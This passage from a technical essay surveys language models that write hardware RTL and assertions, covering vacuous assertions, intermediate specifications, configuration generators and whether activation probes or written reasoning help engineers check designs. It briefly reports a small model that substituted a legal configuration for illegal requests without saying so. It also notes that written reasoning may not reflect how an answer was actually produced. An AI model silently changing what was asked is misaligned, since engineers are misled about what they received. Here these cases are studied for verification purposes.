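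The risk depends on how often the misreadings coincide. If a model misread 10% of specifications, but independently each time, the code and the assertions would both be wrong in about 1% of cases, and the two mistakes might still conflict. If it always misread the same specifications, both would be wrong in 10% of cases. GPT-4o gained very little from five attempts at the experts' descriptions, which suggests that it tends to repeat its choices, although some may be reasonable readings of a vague description.

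When the model sees the RTL, errors in the code can pass more directly into its assertions. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, gave a language model a four-bit adder with a mistake in its carry logic. The faulty expression simplifies to `A & B`, so a carry from one bit is lost at the next unless both inputs there are 1, and 3 + 1 gives 0. The model wrote 14 assertions from this code, and Mali and Karfa could prove only five of them on a correct adder. They don't say how many of the other nine held on the faulty adder, so some may have been wrong for other reasons.

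Writing assertions from the specification alone avoids copying the bug but makes it harder to connect the assertions to the circuit. Of 20 assertions written from the adder's specification, four referred to a signal that did not exist in the RTL. Such an assertion can be vacuous, meaning its "if" part is never true, so the tool proves it without testing anything. In four trials of two assertion-writing systems, Mali and Karfa found that 22% to 33% of the assertions were vacuous. *Knowledge Graphs, the Missing Link in Agentic AI-based Formal Verification* (2026) also reports vacuous properties from agents that use a newer model, GPT-5.2.

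A tool can catch vacuity by checking that the "if" part is reachable. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) requires this check as well as a proof. Its repair system succeeded in all five runs on an arithmetic unit and in none on a counter, where the reachability check kept failing.

It is harder to stop the model from using the RTL as its guide to correct behaviour. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) takes the required behaviour from the specification and uses the RTL only for signal names, connections and enabling conditions. But the RTL excerpt it gives the model includes the statements that drive the relevant signals, so the model can still see some of the logic it is supposed to check. The benchmark *AssertLLM2* (2026) has separate tasks for writing assertions from the specification alone and writing them with faulty RTL in view. Using the same bugs in both tasks would show how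 much seeing the code helps or misleads a model.

### Readable output instead of a readable model

Another option is to have the model write a description that engineers can check more easily than Verilog. *HINT* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer between the specification and the RTL, written in a restricted form of C. This layer describes what the circuit stores, how its control advances and which hardware it shares. For an AES circuit, an engineer can see that a single block performs every round of encryption, and can run the description before any Verilog exists.

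With GPT-5.3-Codex, HINT produced working circuits for all seven arithmetic and cryptographic operators in the main test. For five of them, the model also tried going directly from C to RTL. Both routes succeeded on all five, but HINT needed 10 rounds of repairs instead of 17, and its circuits were 8.9% to 86.1% smaller. It is still uncertain whether the RTL matches the description, because Cheng and colleagues used formal equivalence checking for only one circuit, an eight-bit multiplier, and relied on tests for the others.

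*QiMeng-CRUX* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a short structured text before the code, listing the module's ports, its core functions, and details that are easy to get wrong. The finished model passed 64.7% of VerilogEval's question-and-answer problems, compared with 49.3% for the best earlier model of its kind. A comparison from the first stage of training better isolates the effect of the text. Adding it to otherwise similar training data raised the score from 53.2% to 59.6%.

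An engineer can spot a misreading in this text, but nothing forces the code to follow it. In the second stage of training, the model receives a reward for the text $x$ equal to

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log \pi(y_i \mid r, x, y_{<i})\right),$$

where $r$ is the request, $y_1,\dots,y_L$ are the tokens of the reference code, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives each one. This is a geometric mean, and it rises when the text makes the right code more likely. It doesn't measure whether the text is an accurate account of the code the model goes on to write. The texts also helped other models when Huang and colleagues put them in the prompt, so they evidently contain usable information about the circuit. To test whether the original model relies on them, a researcher could change one detail, such as the reset polarity, and see whether the code changes with it.

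Stepwise refinement makes this link much tighter because the program applies the recorded decisions itself, so an engineer can trace each line of RTL to the decision and requirement behind it. The weak point is the translation from the request into the contract. A language model compares the contract with the original request, but it may make the same mistake as the first model. Li and colleagues say that engineers still have to validate the contract.

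*Learn the Interface, Not the Implementation* (Patel, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reduces what the model writes even further. The task is to produce a memory wrapper, the logic around a memory, that corrects any single wrong bit and detects any two. A model can write the whole circuit, or it can just choose settings such as the memory's depth and width and let a conventional generator write the Verilog. The pass rates below come from a model with a few examples in its prompt, and the token counts are for a wrapper with 512-bit data.

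| What the model writes | Tokens | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flat Verilog | 44,237 | 17% |
| Verilog with `generate` loops | 4,029 | 17% |
| Error-correction matrix and options | 1,161 | 17% |
| Configuration with eight fields | 69 | 83% |

Length explains part of the difference, because flat Verilog fits within the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer only for data up to 32 bits wide. But the matrix fits within the limit and did no better. When the answer is a configuration, the generator does the hardest part, so the result is good evidence for using a generator where one exists but little evidence about circuits that have none. Patel and colleagues studied only one family of error-correcting codes and one generator.

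An engineer can read all eight fields in a few seconds, which no one can do with 44,237 tokens of Verilog, but someone still has to compare the fields with the request. The smallest model, which could write only legal configurations, responded to 41% of illegal requests by substituting a legal configuration without saying so. The generator would then produce a correct circuit that didn't match the request.

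### What could internal methods add?

To be useful, internal methods would have to find problems that these checks miss, or find them sooner. For example, the model's activations might be used to warn that a design is likely to be wrong. Simulating a small module takes little compute, so a warning adds little if the simulator would catch the fault anyway. Warnings would be more useful for faulty designs that pass their tests.

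Suppose 1,000 designs have passed their tests and 50 of them are faulty. An alarm that catches 80% of the faulty designs and wrongly flags 20% of the good ones would raise 230 flags, 40 of them correct. At an hour per review, each fault would take almost six hours to find. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the false-alarm rate and the cost of a missed fault, which can be very high for a manufactured chip. MeltRTL and CASS-RTL report how much steering attention heads improves pass rates, but not how often their correctness signals would flag a working design. For Python, the error alarm that Tahimic and Cheng found in Gemma was only slightly better than chance at ranking wrong answers above right ones.

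Such an alarm also has to beat simpler warnings. Li and colleagues asked a model for five different designs per problem, and for every ambiguous specification at least two of the five behaved differently. Checking for such differences needs no access to activations, though they don't report how often the designs also differ when the specification is clear.

A second use is to choose which lines an engineer should review, as VeriLoC does for timing and congestion and TrojanLoC does for malicious code. The engineer's workload depends on how many harmless lines they have to read for each bad one. If half of TrojanLoC's errors are false alarms, its F1 scores imply that it flags about 4% of harmless lines. In a design of 10,000 lines with 10 malicious ones, it would flag about 9 of the malicious lines and 400 harmless ones. That estimate assumes it works as well on unfamiliar designs as on its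 own test set, where malicious lines were far more common. VeriLoC's false-alarm rate on new projects is also unknown.

The third use is to detect memorised designs. CircuitGuard suppresses features that may reflect memorisation, but it does not report how often those features would wrongly flag an independently written circuit of the same type. A useful test would count the mistakes on both renamed copies and independent designs. A company worried about its own designs can also compare them directly with a model's output. An internal check would add most when the user cannot see the training data, but that user often cannot see the model's activations either.

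### Closed models and written reasoning

Most design teams use the strongest commercial models through a service that returns text but not activations, so only the model's developer can check its internals. A team could run the finished Verilog through an open model and apply a probe there, much as TrojanLoC used CL-Verilog to process Trojans generated by GPT-4.1. This may find suspicious code, but the activations come from the open model, so they cannot show whether the model that wrote the code misinterpreted the request or reproduced a protected circuit from its training data.

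Some models also write out their reasoning, which a team can read without special access. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) warns that plausible reasoning does not show that an assertion is correct, because a wrong assumption about timing can still lead to well-formed code. Correct reasoning may also have little to do with how the model produced its answer. A researcher could test this by changing an active-low reset to active-high in the reasoning only. If the model still writes `negedge rst`, an engineer who approved the design after reading the reasoning would have relied on text that did not determine the reset polarity.
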